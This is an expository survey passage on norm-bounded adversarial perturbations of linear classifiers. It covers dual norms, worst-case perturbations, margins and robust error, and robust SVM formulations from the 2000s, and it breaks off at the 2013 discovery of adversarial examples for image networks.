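# Norm-bounded additive attacks on linear classifiers, at test time and at training time

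## Linear classifiers, margins and norm-bounded attacks

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the word counts of an email or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The classifier multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, sums the products to get w·x, and adds an offset b. It returns the sign of w·x + b, which is +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Here w is the vector of weights. The inputs with a total of zero form a flat surface called the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. All inputs on one side of it get the same label, so theorists also call a linear classifier a halfspace. The perceptron, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine all produce classifiers of this form, but they use different methods to choose w and b from labelled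 examples.

In a norm-bounded additive attack, an adversary adds a vector δ, the perturbation, to an input x, so that the classifier receives x + δ. The adversary may choose any δ whose length is at most r, the attack radius. Interest in such attacks grew rapidly with neural networks, whose output can change after an alteration to a picture that no person would notice. Finding the worst δ is a hard search problem for a neural network, but it takes only a few lines of algebra for a linear classifier. In the linear case, the answer depends only on how one measures length and how far the examples lie from the boundary.

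### Three norms and their duals

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The perturbations of ℓ2 norm at most r form a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. Its ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes (a cube in three dimensions), and an adversary confined to it may change every coordinate by up to r at once. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Its ball is a diamond with corners on the axes (an octahedron in three dimensions), and the adversary must divide a total change of at most r among all the coordinates. For the same r, the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so an ℓ∞ adversary can use every perturbation available to an ℓ2 adversary, as well as others.

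Which norm is realistic depends on the application. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, reads the ℓ∞ bound as a model of many tiny coordinate changes and the ℓ2 bound as a limit on Euclidean size, and concedes that neither models human perception perfectly. The ℓ1 bound would suit a spammer who is limited in the total number of words they can add to an email. Each bound makes the adversary's power explicit, and without that it is hard to prove anything.

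The dual norm determines how far an adversary can move a weighted sum. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. *The duality between maximum separation and minimum distance* (Bremner, 2008) describes this geometrically. The polar of a unit ball is the set of all w for which w·δ is at most 1 for every δ in the ball, and it is the unit ball of the dual norm. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, and each is the polar of the other.

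Hölder's inequality is the same fact for vectors of any size:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖.

For the family of ℓp norms, of which these three are members, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

### The worst perturbation

Take an example x with label y, which is +1 or −1, and call y(w·x + b) its score. The score is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. After an attack the score becomes

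y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

The adversary has no influence over the first term. By Hölder's inequality the second term cannot fall below −r‖w‖∗, so the score cannot fall below

y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖∗.

Some allowed perturbation always reaches this floor:

- In ℓ2 it is δ = −y r w/‖w‖₂, a step of length r straight at the boundary. The score drops by r‖w‖₂.
- In ℓ∞ it is δᵢ = −y r sign(wᵢ). Every coordinate moves by the full r in the harmful direction, and the score drops by r times the sum of the absolute weights.
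- In ℓ1 the adversary puts the whole budget on the single coordinate with the largest absolute weight. The score drops by r times that weight.

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) includes, in a proof, a formula for the norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. With w scaled to dual norm 1, the perturbation has coordinates of size r|wᵢ|^(q−1), with signs chosen to lower the score. This gives the ℓ2 step at q = 2 and the ℓ∞ attack, in which every coordinate has size r, at q = 1. As q grows, a larger share of the change goes to the coordinate with the largest weight. The formula does not apply at ℓ1, where q is infinite and the adversary needs the separate method above.

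For all of these norms, the worst δ depends on the weights and the label but not on x, so an adversary who knows w can compute two vectors, one for each class, and reuse them on every input.

Setting the worst score to zero gives the smallest radius at which an attack can succeed:

r = y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗.

This is also the distance from x to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states the ℓ2 case as a lemma and gives the perturbation that reaches the boundary. Yu (2024) derives the distance for an arbitrary norm in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, lecture notes from the University of Waterloo.

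A small example shows the difference between the norms. Let w = (3, 4), b = 0, x = (2, 1) and y = +1. The score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest radius | Perturbation | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−10/7, −10/7) | (4/7, −3/7) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) | (2, −1.5) |

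All three points lie exactly on the boundary. For the ℓ2 attack, 3·0.8 − 4·0.6 = 0; for the ℓ∞ attack, 12/7 − 12/7 = 0; for the ℓ1 attack, 6 − 6 = 0. The slightest further push in the same direction turns the answer to −1. (Whether landing on the boundary already counts as a success is a matter of convention, and the convention turns out to matter a little later on.)

The values in the radius column cannot be compared directly because each is measured in a different norm. The ℓ∞ attack has the smallest radius, but its Euclidean length is about 2.02, slightly more than the ℓ2 attack's 2. The ℓ1 attack has the greatest Euclidean length, 2.5, but the smallest total change over all coordinates. The total is 2.8 for the ℓ2 attack and about 2.86 for the ℓ∞ attack.

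The formula for the worst score also simplifies training. Learning algorithms usually minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function of the score that stands in for the count of errors. Adversarial training minimises the worst value of that loss over all allowed perturbations of each training example, which looks like an optimisation problem inside another one. For linear classifiers the inner problem goes away. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove for ℓ2 attacks that if the loss falls as the score rises, its worst value is simply the loss at the reduced score, y(w·x) − r‖w‖₂. They add that a convex loss stays convex under this change. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the ℓ∞ version for logistic regression, where the loss on an example becomes

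ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + r‖w‖₁)).

In the example above, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1 lowers the score from 10 to 3 and raises the logistic loss from about 0.00005 to about 0.05, a thousandfold increase. The classifier still labels the input correctly.

### The margin

The margin γ of a classifier on a set of examples is the distance, in the attacker's norm, from the decision boundary to the nearest example, provided that the classifier labels all of them correctly:

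γ = the smallest value of y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗ over the examples.

Charles and colleagues describe the margin γ as the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on some example, which is what the previous calculation gives. The score must be divided by ‖w‖∗ because multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten without moving the boundary or making any attack harder. Usage of the word "margin" varies in the literature. Yu notes that people often call the undivided score a margin, and Bremner uses the word for the whole gap between the two classes, which is twice γ when the boundary is halfway between them.

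Adding a second example, (−2, −1) with label −1, leaves the margins of the classifier with weights (3, 4) unchanged by symmetry, at 2 in ℓ2, 10/7 in ℓ∞ and 2.5 in ℓ1. Other weights give larger margins. The largest possible margin is √5 ≈ 2.24 in ℓ2, with weights (2, 1); 2 in ℓ∞, with weights (1, 0); and 3 in ℓ1, with weights (1, 1). A separating classifier with the largest possible margin is called a maximum-margin classifier, and this example shows that it depends on the norm. A learner who maximizes the ℓ2 margin therefore generally doesn't get the best boundary against ℓ∞ attacks.

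The distance between the two points is 2√5 in ℓ2, 4 in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ1, and the best margin in each norm is half that distance. More generally, the largest margin that any linear classifier with a free offset can have on a separable data set is half the distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its examples. In two dimensions, it is the region that a rubber band stretched around the examples would enclose.

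One half of the proof shows that no classifier can have a margin greater than half the distance between the hulls. Suppose a classifier has margin γ. Then every positive example satisfies w·x + b ≥ γ‖w‖∗, and so does every average u of positive examples. Similarly, every average v of negative examples satisfies −(w·v + b) ≥ γ‖w‖∗. Adding the two inequalities gives w·(u − v) ≥ 2γ‖w‖∗. By Hölder's inequality, the left side is at most ‖w‖∗‖u − v‖, so u and v are at least 2γ apart.

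The other half requires a classifier that reaches the bound, which Yu constructs in two ways. The algebraic way minimizes w·(u − v) over points u and v in the two hulls, then maximizes the result over weight vectors w of dual norm at most 1. A minimax theorem allows swapping the two steps. For fixed u and v, the maximum of w·(u − v) is ‖u − v‖ by the definition of the dual norm, and the minimum of ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the hulls. Placing the offset halfway gives each class a margin of half that distance. The geometric way finds the closest pair of points in the two hulls and runs the boundary through their midpoint. In ℓ2 the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining them; in other norms its normal vector comes from the slope of the norm.

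If the convex hulls of the classes share a point, no linear classifier can separate the classes. Yu credits J. Rosen, in 1965, with being among the first to recognise that classes are linearly separable exactly when their hulls are disjoint, decades before adversarial attacks became a concern.

### Robust error equals margin error

The statements so far concern a fixed set of examples, but a learner's goal is to classify new ones, drawn at random from some distribution of inputs and labels. The robust error of a classifier at radius r is the probability that, for a random example, some perturbation of norm at most r makes the classifier disagree with the example's label. The r-margin error is the probability that a random example does not lie on the correct side of the boundary with distance r to spare. Checking this margin condition requires only the example's signed distance to the boundary,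 whereas the definition of robust error involves infinitely many perturbed inputs per example.

Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the two are equal, and they build their algorithm on the equality, which they label Fact 1. They write γ both for the radius and for the required distance; with r in both places the statement runs as follows. Let sgn(t) be +1 for t ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, let the classifier be sgn(w·x) with w not zero, and let u = w/‖w‖∗ be the same weights scaled to dual norm 1. Then, for any distribution,

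robust error of w at radius r = probability that sgn(u·x − y r) ≠ y.

We prove this for one fixed example. Scaling does not change any label, so we can work with u. As δ ranges over the ball of radius r, u·(x + δ) takes every value from u·x − r to u·x + r, by the worst-perturbation formula applied once in each direction.

Suppose y = +1. Some perturbed input gets the wrong label exactly when the lowest value, u·x − r, is negative, which is the condition sgn(u·x − r) ≠ +1.

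If instead y = −1, some perturbed input gets the wrong label exactly when the highest value, u·x + r, is at least zero, which is equivalent to sgn(u·x + r) ≠ −1.

Both conditions are instances of sgn(u·x − y r) ≠ y, so they hold for exactly the same examples and have the same probability. The printed proof has −r where it should have −y r, which makes the negative case wrong, but correcting this fixes the proof. The paper states the result for p ≥ 2 and for boundaries through the origin, but neither restriction is necessary. The same reasoning holds for every norm, and for an offset b if b is also divided by ‖w‖∗.

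Under the convention sgn(0) = +1, a positive example at distance exactly r from the boundary is safe, but a negative one at the same distance is not. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama count every tie as an error in a later corrigendum to their 2020 paper *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. For unit-length weights and ℓ2 attacks, their robust loss is 1 exactly when y(w·x) ≤ r, for both labels. The two conventions give different error rates only if the distribution puts positive probability on that exact distance, which is rare in practice but occurs in worked examples and worst-case constructions.

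The identity lets us apply an older theory of large-margin classifiers, which researchers had studied for decades for reasons that had little to do with attacks. Any method that finds a halfspace with small margin error is therefore also a defence. Finding such a halfspace can take a great deal of computation when some labels are wrong.

### Two meanings of γ, and what happens as r grows

Because of this identity, γ often stands for two different quantities. In Diakonikolas and colleagues' paper, γ is the distance by which the adversary may move inputs, and the learner's task is to keep the boundary that far away. In other work, γ is the margin of the true classifier, meaning that a linear rule assigns the correct labels and every input the distribution can produce lies at distance at least γ from its boundary. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) points out that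 adding any vector shorter than γ then leaves the true label of every such input unchanged. In this second sense, γ does not depend on the learner, and it limits which attacks are certain to preserve labels. The rest of this discussion uses r for the distance the adversary may move an input and γ for the margin.

Being shorter than γ is sufficient but not necessary for a perturbation to preserve labels, because one parallel to the true boundary preserves every label at any length. If the true rule has weights (2, 1), the vector (100, −200) is about 224 units long but adds 200 − 200 = 0 to every weighted sum. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the distribution, not inputs that someone has already perturbed. An ℓ2 step of length 2 can move the point (2, 1) from distance 2.24 to distance 0.24 from that boundary, and a second, much smaller step can then change the true label.

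Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier with an offset can have on a given data set, and suppose the adversary may move each example by up to r. Whether a perfect defence exists depends only on how r compares with γ. The convex hull of all the points that one class's examples can be moved to is the class's original hull thickened by r on all sides. The original hulls of the two classes are 2γ apart, so the thickened hulls are 2γ − 2r apart when r < γ.

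When r < γ, the thickened hulls are disjoint, and the maximum-margin classifier classifies every perturbed example correctly with a margin of at least γ − r. Charles and colleagues prove this for ℓ2 and assume r < γ throughout. Feng and Paudice make the matching assumption for ℓ∞ attacks, which they call robust linear separability. It requires that a halfspace can still separate the original examples and all their allowed perturbations, with labels unchanged. They measure the remaining margin in ℓ2 although the attack is in ℓ∞, so their "robust margin" generally differs from γ − r.

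**When r equals γ**, the thickened hulls touch. They share a point, which a linear classifier would have to put on both sides of its boundary to be right on every perturbed example. No linear classifier can do this, however it breaks ties. In the two-point data set with r = √5 in ℓ2, the adversary can move either example to the origin, where even a nonlinear classifier couldn't tell which one it was. If perturbations must be strictly shorter than γ, as in Manoj and Blum's guarantee, the maximum-margin classifier still classifies every perturbed example correctly.

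When **r is above γ**, the thickened hulls overlap, and every linear classifier gets some allowed perturbation of some example wrong. The robust error can still be small. By the identity above, it is the share of examples that lie too close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so if one email in a hundred is like that, a robust error of 1% is possible. A larger problem is that if γ is also the margin of the true rule, some perturbations longer than γ change the correct answer. Robust error is still measured against the original label, so it counts the true rule as wrong on such inputs. A learner who minimises robust error at a radius well above γ may therefore be learning to ignore differences that change the correct answer.

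Whether a perfect defence exists also depends on the norm. For the same two points, the largest margin is 2 in ℓ∞, 2.24 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ1. An adversary with radius 2.1 therefore defeats every linear classifier in ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 and ℓ1 some linear classifier still classifies both points correctly under any attack of that radius.

When labels come from a linear rule with margin γ on the whole distribution, that rule separates any sample with margin at least γ, so the largest margin on the sample is also at least γ. If r is below γ, every perturbation of norm at most r preserves the true label, and the true rule withstands all of them, but the learner is not guaranteed to find a classifier that does.

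### Attacks at test time and at training time

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. In training-stage attacks, which NIST calls poisoning, the adversary may control part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. In deployment-stage attacks, the model is already trained and the adversary modifies its inputs; NIST calls the usual form evasion. In a test-time additive attack on a linear classifier, the weights are fixed and the adversary adds the perturbation δ to an input that the classifier is about to label. In a training-time attack, the adversary adds δ to the examples from which the learner computes the weights.

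The results so far on worst perturbations concern test time. A training-time attack has no comparable general formula, because its effect depends on the learning algorithm. In the two-point data set, the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier trained on (2, 1) and (−2, −1) has weights proportional to (2, 1), which we also assume to be the true rule. An adversary with radius 1 can shift the training points to (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Both keep their true labels, since each started at distance √5 from the true boundary. The learned weights are now proportional to (1, 0), so the classifier ignores the second coordinate. It therefore assigns −1 to the unperturbed test input (−1, 8), whose true label is +1 and which lies about 2.7 from the true boundary, beyond the margin. A defence against perturbed test inputs would not have prevented this error, and Zhao makes the general point that protection against one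 kind of attack need not carry over to the other.

Some attacks, such as backdoor attacks, act at both training time and test time. The adversary plants mislabelled training examples that carry a chosen pattern and later adds the same pattern to test inputs. Manoj and Blum require that the pattern preserve true labels, and one way to ensure this is to use γ.

A perturbation can cause an error without changing the true label because the learned classifier's boundary can differ from the true rule's. The margin of the true rule is how far an input can move in any direction before its correct label can change, and the margin of the learned classifier is how far it can move before the classifier's answer can change. If the learned margin is smaller, an adversary with any perturbation radius between the two can fool the classifier while preserving the correct label.

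There can be a lot of room for attack even when the learner makes no mistakes on its training data. The true rule is still (2, 1), with an ℓ2 margin of 2.24 on the two clean training points. The weights (−1, 2.1) also classify both points correctly, with a score of 0.1 on each. Their ℓ2 norm is about 2.33, so their margin is about 0.04. A perturbation of length 0.05, about 1/45 of the true rule's margin, can therefore flip their prediction on either point. Requiring only zero training errors does not favor (2, 1) over (−1, 2.1).

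## 2002 to 2009: training data that may have been shifted

A classifier can make no training errors and still have a boundary that almost touches the training points, as the weights (−1, 2.1) did. That is a bigger problem when the points themselves are inaccurate. Sensors are noisy, records have gaps, and spammers change their wording. In the early 2000s several researchers approached this through robust optimisation, which assumes only that the uncertain data lie in some set, the uncertainty set, and looks for the decision with the best worst case over that set. Here the uncertain data are the training inputs. For an observed input x, the true input is assumed to be x − δ for some δ in the uncertainty set, and training chooses w and b to minimise the largest loss that any such δ could cause.

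In this setup the learner chooses w before the worst δ is computed, as in a test-time attack, so the formulas for the worst perturbation still apply. A poisoning adversary moves before the learner, and robust optimisation only partly defends against this. Consider the earlier adversary, who erases the second coordinate of both training points. A learner who allows for shifts of length 1 and maximises the remaining margin still ends up with weights proportional to (1, 0). These weights classify both original training points correctly, as robust optimisation guarantees, but misclassify the test input (−1, 8).

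### What the early models assumed about the shift

For separable data, the support vector machine (SVM) is the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. It minimises ‖w‖₂ subject to every training score being at least 1. At the solution the smallest score is exactly 1 and the margin is 1/‖w‖₂, so minimising the norm maximises the margin. El Ghaoui (2002), in the workshop slides *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, interprets this as surrounding each training point with a sphere of radius r and finding the largest r at which a linear boundary still separates the two classes of spheres. By the thickened-hull argument, that radius is the maximum margin γ. If cubes replace the spheres, the quantity to minimise becomes the ℓ1 norm of w, because ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞.

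Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, placed the uncertainty in the distribution of each class instead of in single examples. They assume that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class (covariance is how much the features vary, separately and together). Their classifier minimises the largest misclassification probability over all distributions with those means and covariances. If each class mean lies κ standard deviations from the boundary, that probability is at most 1/(1 + κ²). A picture in El Ghaoui's slides has κ = 2.87, which gives a bound of about 11%. For normal distributions the true figure would be about 0.2%. The bound is much higher because it assumes so little about the distributions. The means and covariances are estimates, so the slides also allow for errors in them. An error in a mean is subtracted from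 κ. To allow for errors in a covariance, the learner adds a constant to each feature's variance, which is a form of regularisation (discouraging large weights).

The later models start from the SVM for data that no linear classifier can separate, which replaces the strict requirement on scores with the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

The hinge loss is 0 for a score of 3, 0.6 for a score of 0.4, and 3 for a score of −2. It also penalises correct answers with scores below 1. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the total loss is an upper bound on the number of errors. The usual soft-margin SVM minimises ½‖w‖₂² plus a constant C times the total hinge loss.

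In 2004 Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, assumed that each training input follows its own normal distribution, with mean x̄ and covariance Σ. They had missing values in mind: one can estimate a missing entry from the others, along with how unreliable the estimate is. The condition on each example's score must then hold with a chosen probability, say 90%. This turns out to be the same as demanding it at every point of an ellipsoid around x̄:

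y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + r‖Σ^½ w‖₂,

where ξ is the loss charged to the example and r grows with the chosen probability. If Σ is the identity matrix, the ellipsoid is an ℓ2 ball of radius r and the last term is the familiar r‖w‖₂.

They tested this on three public data sets by deleting half the features from 50% or 90% of the examples, and compared it with an SVM that replaced each missing value with its estimated mean. The robust classifier's worst-case error was only slightly lower when 50% of the examples had missing features, and clearly lower when 90% did.

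Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, dropped the assumption of normality and assumed only a mean and covariance for each example. The optimisation problem keeps its form, but the ellipsoids grow. The value of r rises from about 1.28 to 3 for 90% confidence, and from 2.33 to nearly 10 for 99%.

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) considers an adversary that may set up to K features of each input to zero, as when a camera's pixels die or a telltale word disappears from spam. The deletions happen after training, and the learner prepares for them by minimising the worst-case hinge loss on the training set. No norm bounds the change. Deleting a word that occurs fifty times moves the input by 50, while deleting an absent word changes nothing. The worst deletion therefore depends on x,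 unlike the worst perturbation in a norm ball. With weights (3, 4) and input (2, 1), the features contribute 6 and 4 to the score, so deleting the first does more harm, although an ℓ1 adversary would attack the second, which has the larger weight.

Globerson and Roweis ran a synthetic test with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from test inputs with increasing probability. The error of an ordinary SVM rose, while that of their classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant. They also considered an adversary who must delete the same features from every example. This adversary is weaker, but the computation is harder, and they found no efficient method for it when K is large.

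### One ball per example, or one budget for all

Suppose each of m training examples may move anywhere within its own ball of radius r. By the worst-score formula, the total hinge loss becomes the sum over examples of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + r‖w‖∗).

The dual norm appears inside each hinge term. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives the same expression for perturbations of the inputs to a neural network's final linear layer.

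In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008, journal version 2009), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor objected that bounding each example's shift separately by r is too pessimistic for noise. The worst case moves all positive examples by the full r in one direction and all negative examples by r in the opposite direction. Independent measurement errors would hardly ever line up like that. They proposed limiting the total size of the shifts instead, for instance by requiring ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c. The adversary may use all of c on one example or divide it among several.

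The two limits lead to different results even on four examples with a single feature. Suppose the classifier has w = 1 and b = 0.

| Input | Label | Score | Hinge loss | Loss if every example moves by 1 | Loss if only the last moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 | 4 |

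With a separate ball of radius 1 around each example, the worst total is 5. Two of the four shifts have no effect, since a score can fall from 3 to 2 without incurring any loss. With a shared budget of 1, the worst total is 4, which the adversary can reach by moving either the misclassified example from 2 to 3 or the example at 1 to 0. Forcing the adversary to divide the same budget equally among the four examples would reduce the worst total to 3.5.

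The increase from 3 to 4 is exactly c‖w‖∗. Xu and colleagues prove that when no linear classifier separates the data, a shared budget c always adds c‖w‖∗ to the worst-case total hinge loss, once and outside the hinge terms. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. Bertsimas and Fertis independently observed the linear case in 2008.

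### The theorem and its proof

The result, their Theorem 3, covers more than sums of norms and requires two definitions. An atomic uncertainty set N₀ is a bounded set of vectors that contains zero and extends equally far in opposite directions. This means that for any weights w, the largest value of w·δ over vectors δ in the set is finite and equal to the largest value of −w·δ. Norm balls and ellipsoids centred at zero are examples.

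A sublinear aggregated uncertainty set N is a set of lists (δ₁, …, δₘ), with one shift for each example, that satisfies two conditions:

- N includes every list in which a single example, whichever one the adversary likes, moves by a member of N₀ and all the others stay put.
- Every list in N has the form (α₁δ₁, …, αₘδₘ), where each δᵢ belongs to N₀ and the fractions αᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1.

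When N₀ is the ball of radius c, the lists whose norms sum to at most c form one such set, and the lists in which only one example moves form another.

The theorem applies when the training data are not linearly separable. For every w and b, the largest total hinge loss over N equals the total hinge loss on the observed data plus the largest value of w·δ over N₀. For the ball of radius c, the extra term is c‖w‖∗. The equality still holds if any further penalty on w and b is added to both sides.

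**The worst case is at least this large.** Because the data are not separable, any choice of w and b misclassifies at least one example. That example's hinge loss is positive, so lowering its score by one unit raises its loss by one unit. N must allow the adversary to move this example alone by the worst perturbation in N₀, which raises the total loss by c‖w‖∗.

**The worst case is no larger.** For any list in N, the shift αᵢδᵢ lowers the score of example i by at most αᵢc‖w‖∗. Hinge loss never rises by more than the score falls, so that example's loss rises by at most the same amount. The fractions αᵢ sum to 1, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖∗.

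It follows that an adversary who may move only one example does as much harm as one who can spread the same budget over the whole sample, but this depends on the loss. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) studies linear regression with squared error and a shared budget that limits the sum of the p-th powers of the shifts, with p at least 2. For p = 2 and a total budget of nr², the largest sum of squared errors on n examples is (R + r√n‖w‖∗)², where R is the square root of the original sum. The adversary reaches this maximum by spreading the budget, moving each example in proportion to its existing error.

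### Where separable data break the argument

Only the lower bound uses the assumption that the data are not separable. For the earlier points (2, 1) and (−2, −1), which have ℓ2 margin γ = √5 ≈ 2.24, weights of length 1 in the direction (2, 1) give both points a score of 2.24. A shared budget of 1 can lower one score to 1.24, but the loss there is still 0, so the true worst-case loss is 0, while the formula gives 1.

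The two problems also have different minimisers. With c = 1, the weights (3, 4) and (2, 1) both have a worst-case loss of zero, so both solve the robust problem. The penalised problem has a single solution, (0.4, 0.2), which points in the maximum-margin direction.

The lower bound holds whenever at least one example has a score of at most 1, even if none is misclassified. For separable data, whether the two problems are equivalent therefore depends on whether c exceeds γ. If c < γ, a scaled-up maximum-margin classifier has zero worst-case loss, whereas the penalised loss is never zero, so the problems are not equivalent. If c > γ, consider any classifier whose scores all exceed 1. The adversary does best to apply the whole perturbation to the example nearest the boundary, which gives a worst-case loss of 1 + (c − margin)‖w‖∗. Shrinking w and b together reduces this loss until the smallest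 score reaches 1, where the worst-case and penalised losses are equal again. Both problems therefore have the same solutions. For the two points with c = 3, both are solved by w = (0.4, 0.2), with a value of about 1.34.

Kernel SVMs apply a linear classifier to transformed features, and for some of them the transformed data are normally separable. Xu and colleagues note that, with the popular Gaussian kernel, the transformed data are always separable and the penalised loss is in general only an upper bound on the worst case. This qualifies their claim that the standard kernel SVM is implicitly a robust classifier.

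### A theorem that later work cites loosely

The result of Xu and colleagues constrains the sum of the norms of the displacements, but some later work describes it as robustness to moving each point within a ball. The abstract of Ginodi's master's thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010), credits the paper with an equivalence in which an adversary may displace points within a ball of fixed radius, although the thesis's introduction states the constraint correctly. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) credits the same paper with the framework for its model, which has an ℓ2 ball around every example. Its formula for that model is right, but Xu and colleagues attribute separate sets for each example to earlier work and present their own set as the alternative.

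In the table, the penalised loss with c = 1 is 4, but moving every example by 1 produces a loss of 5, so the penalised loss is not a guaranteed upper bound. If each of m examples can shift independently by up to r, a penalty on w needs c = mr to guarantee a bound, since the shifts could add up to that much. With a thousand examples, c is a thousand times r, which is usually far too cautious because examples well clear of the boundary add nothing to the worst-case loss.

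### From the budget to the usual SVM

The theorem's penalty is c‖w‖, whereas the usual SVM has ½‖w‖₂². Xu and colleagues point out that the two formulations are equivalent up to a change of coefficient. They are equivalent because a solution under either penalty has the smallest hinge loss possible for its length. If a nonzero w* solves the usual SVM, it also solves the unsquared problem with c = ‖w*‖₂/C, since the two penalties have the same gradient at w* once the SVM objective is divided by C. For example, if C = 10 and w* has length 2, the shared budget c is 0.2. The budget depends on the length of w*, so it is known only after training, and the same C can give very different amounts of protection on different data sets.

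The robust reading also suggests ways to choose c. If one can simulate the noise, c can be the total shift that the noise exceeds only 5% of the time. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on the loss on the true inputs with 95% probability. If one has a probability distribution over the total shift and wants to minimise the average worst-case loss, c should be the mean of that distribution.

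Xu and colleagues also use robustness to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. They treat a test sample as a shifted copy of the training sample. If the inputs are bounded, the share of test examples that can be paired with a training example of the same label within distance c approaches 1 as both samples grow. The upper half of the proof then limits the loss on the paired examples. This gives a new proof that SVMs are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the best achievable as data accumulate, but it is a weak explanation of why they work well in practice. The pairing argument divides the input space into cells of side c/√d. For ten features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, that is about 280 million cells for each label, and the argument needs enough data to fill those where examples are likely to fall.

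### Examples with unequal radii

Separate balls remain the natural model when the learner knows that some examples are less reliable than others. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, give example i its own ℓ2 radius rᵢ and define the robust max-margin classifier, for boundaries through the origin, as the shortest w that satisfies

y(w·x) ≥ 1 + rᵢ‖w‖₂

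for every example. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ shows what this does: it maximises the smallest value of distance to the boundary minus radius.

In a two-point example with boundaries through the origin, the uncertain point is (2, 0), with label +1 and radius 1, and the reliable point is (0, −2), with label −1 and radius 0. The ordinary maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). It keeps both points about 1.41 from the boundary, but a shift could bring the uncertain one within 0.41. The robust classifier's direction is roughly (0.91, 0.41), which puts the uncertain point 1.82 from the boundary and the reliable one 0.82, so both stay at least 0.82 away under any allowed shift.

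Salehi and Hassibi prove that if all the radii equal r, the classifier exists exactly when r < γ and has the same direction as the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. For unequal radii, they show that the classifier exists if the largest radius is below γ. It can also exist when the largest radius is above γ. In the example, γ is 1.41, but a radius of 1.5 on the first point still leaves both points about 0.45 to spare. They also simulated 100 examples with 40 features and perturbed 40% of them. The two classifiers had similar test error when the perturbations were small, and the robust one had lower error when they were large. Adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the robust classifier's direction, though slowly.

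Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, apply the idea that robustness can replace regularisation to uncertainty sets that are not norm balls. In an SVM experiment, they drop the penalty on w and give each training point its own uncertainty set. They avoid norm balls because they model quantities that must be positive, and a large enough ball around a positive value includes negative ones. They instead measure a change by t − ln t − 1, where t is the ratio of the new value to the old. This measure is about 0.19 when a value is halved and 0.31 when it is doubled, and it grows without limit as the new value approaches zero. The resulting set extends further above the original value than below it, so it is not atomic, and the term it contributes to the worst case is not a norm of w.

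## 2013 to 2018: why small test-time changes add up in high dimension

The robust classifiers of the 2000s guarded against noise, missing values and rewritten spam, all predictable causes of error. Image classifiers turned out to fail on much smaller changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to a picture that would make a network assign it a wrong label they had chosen. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one set, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

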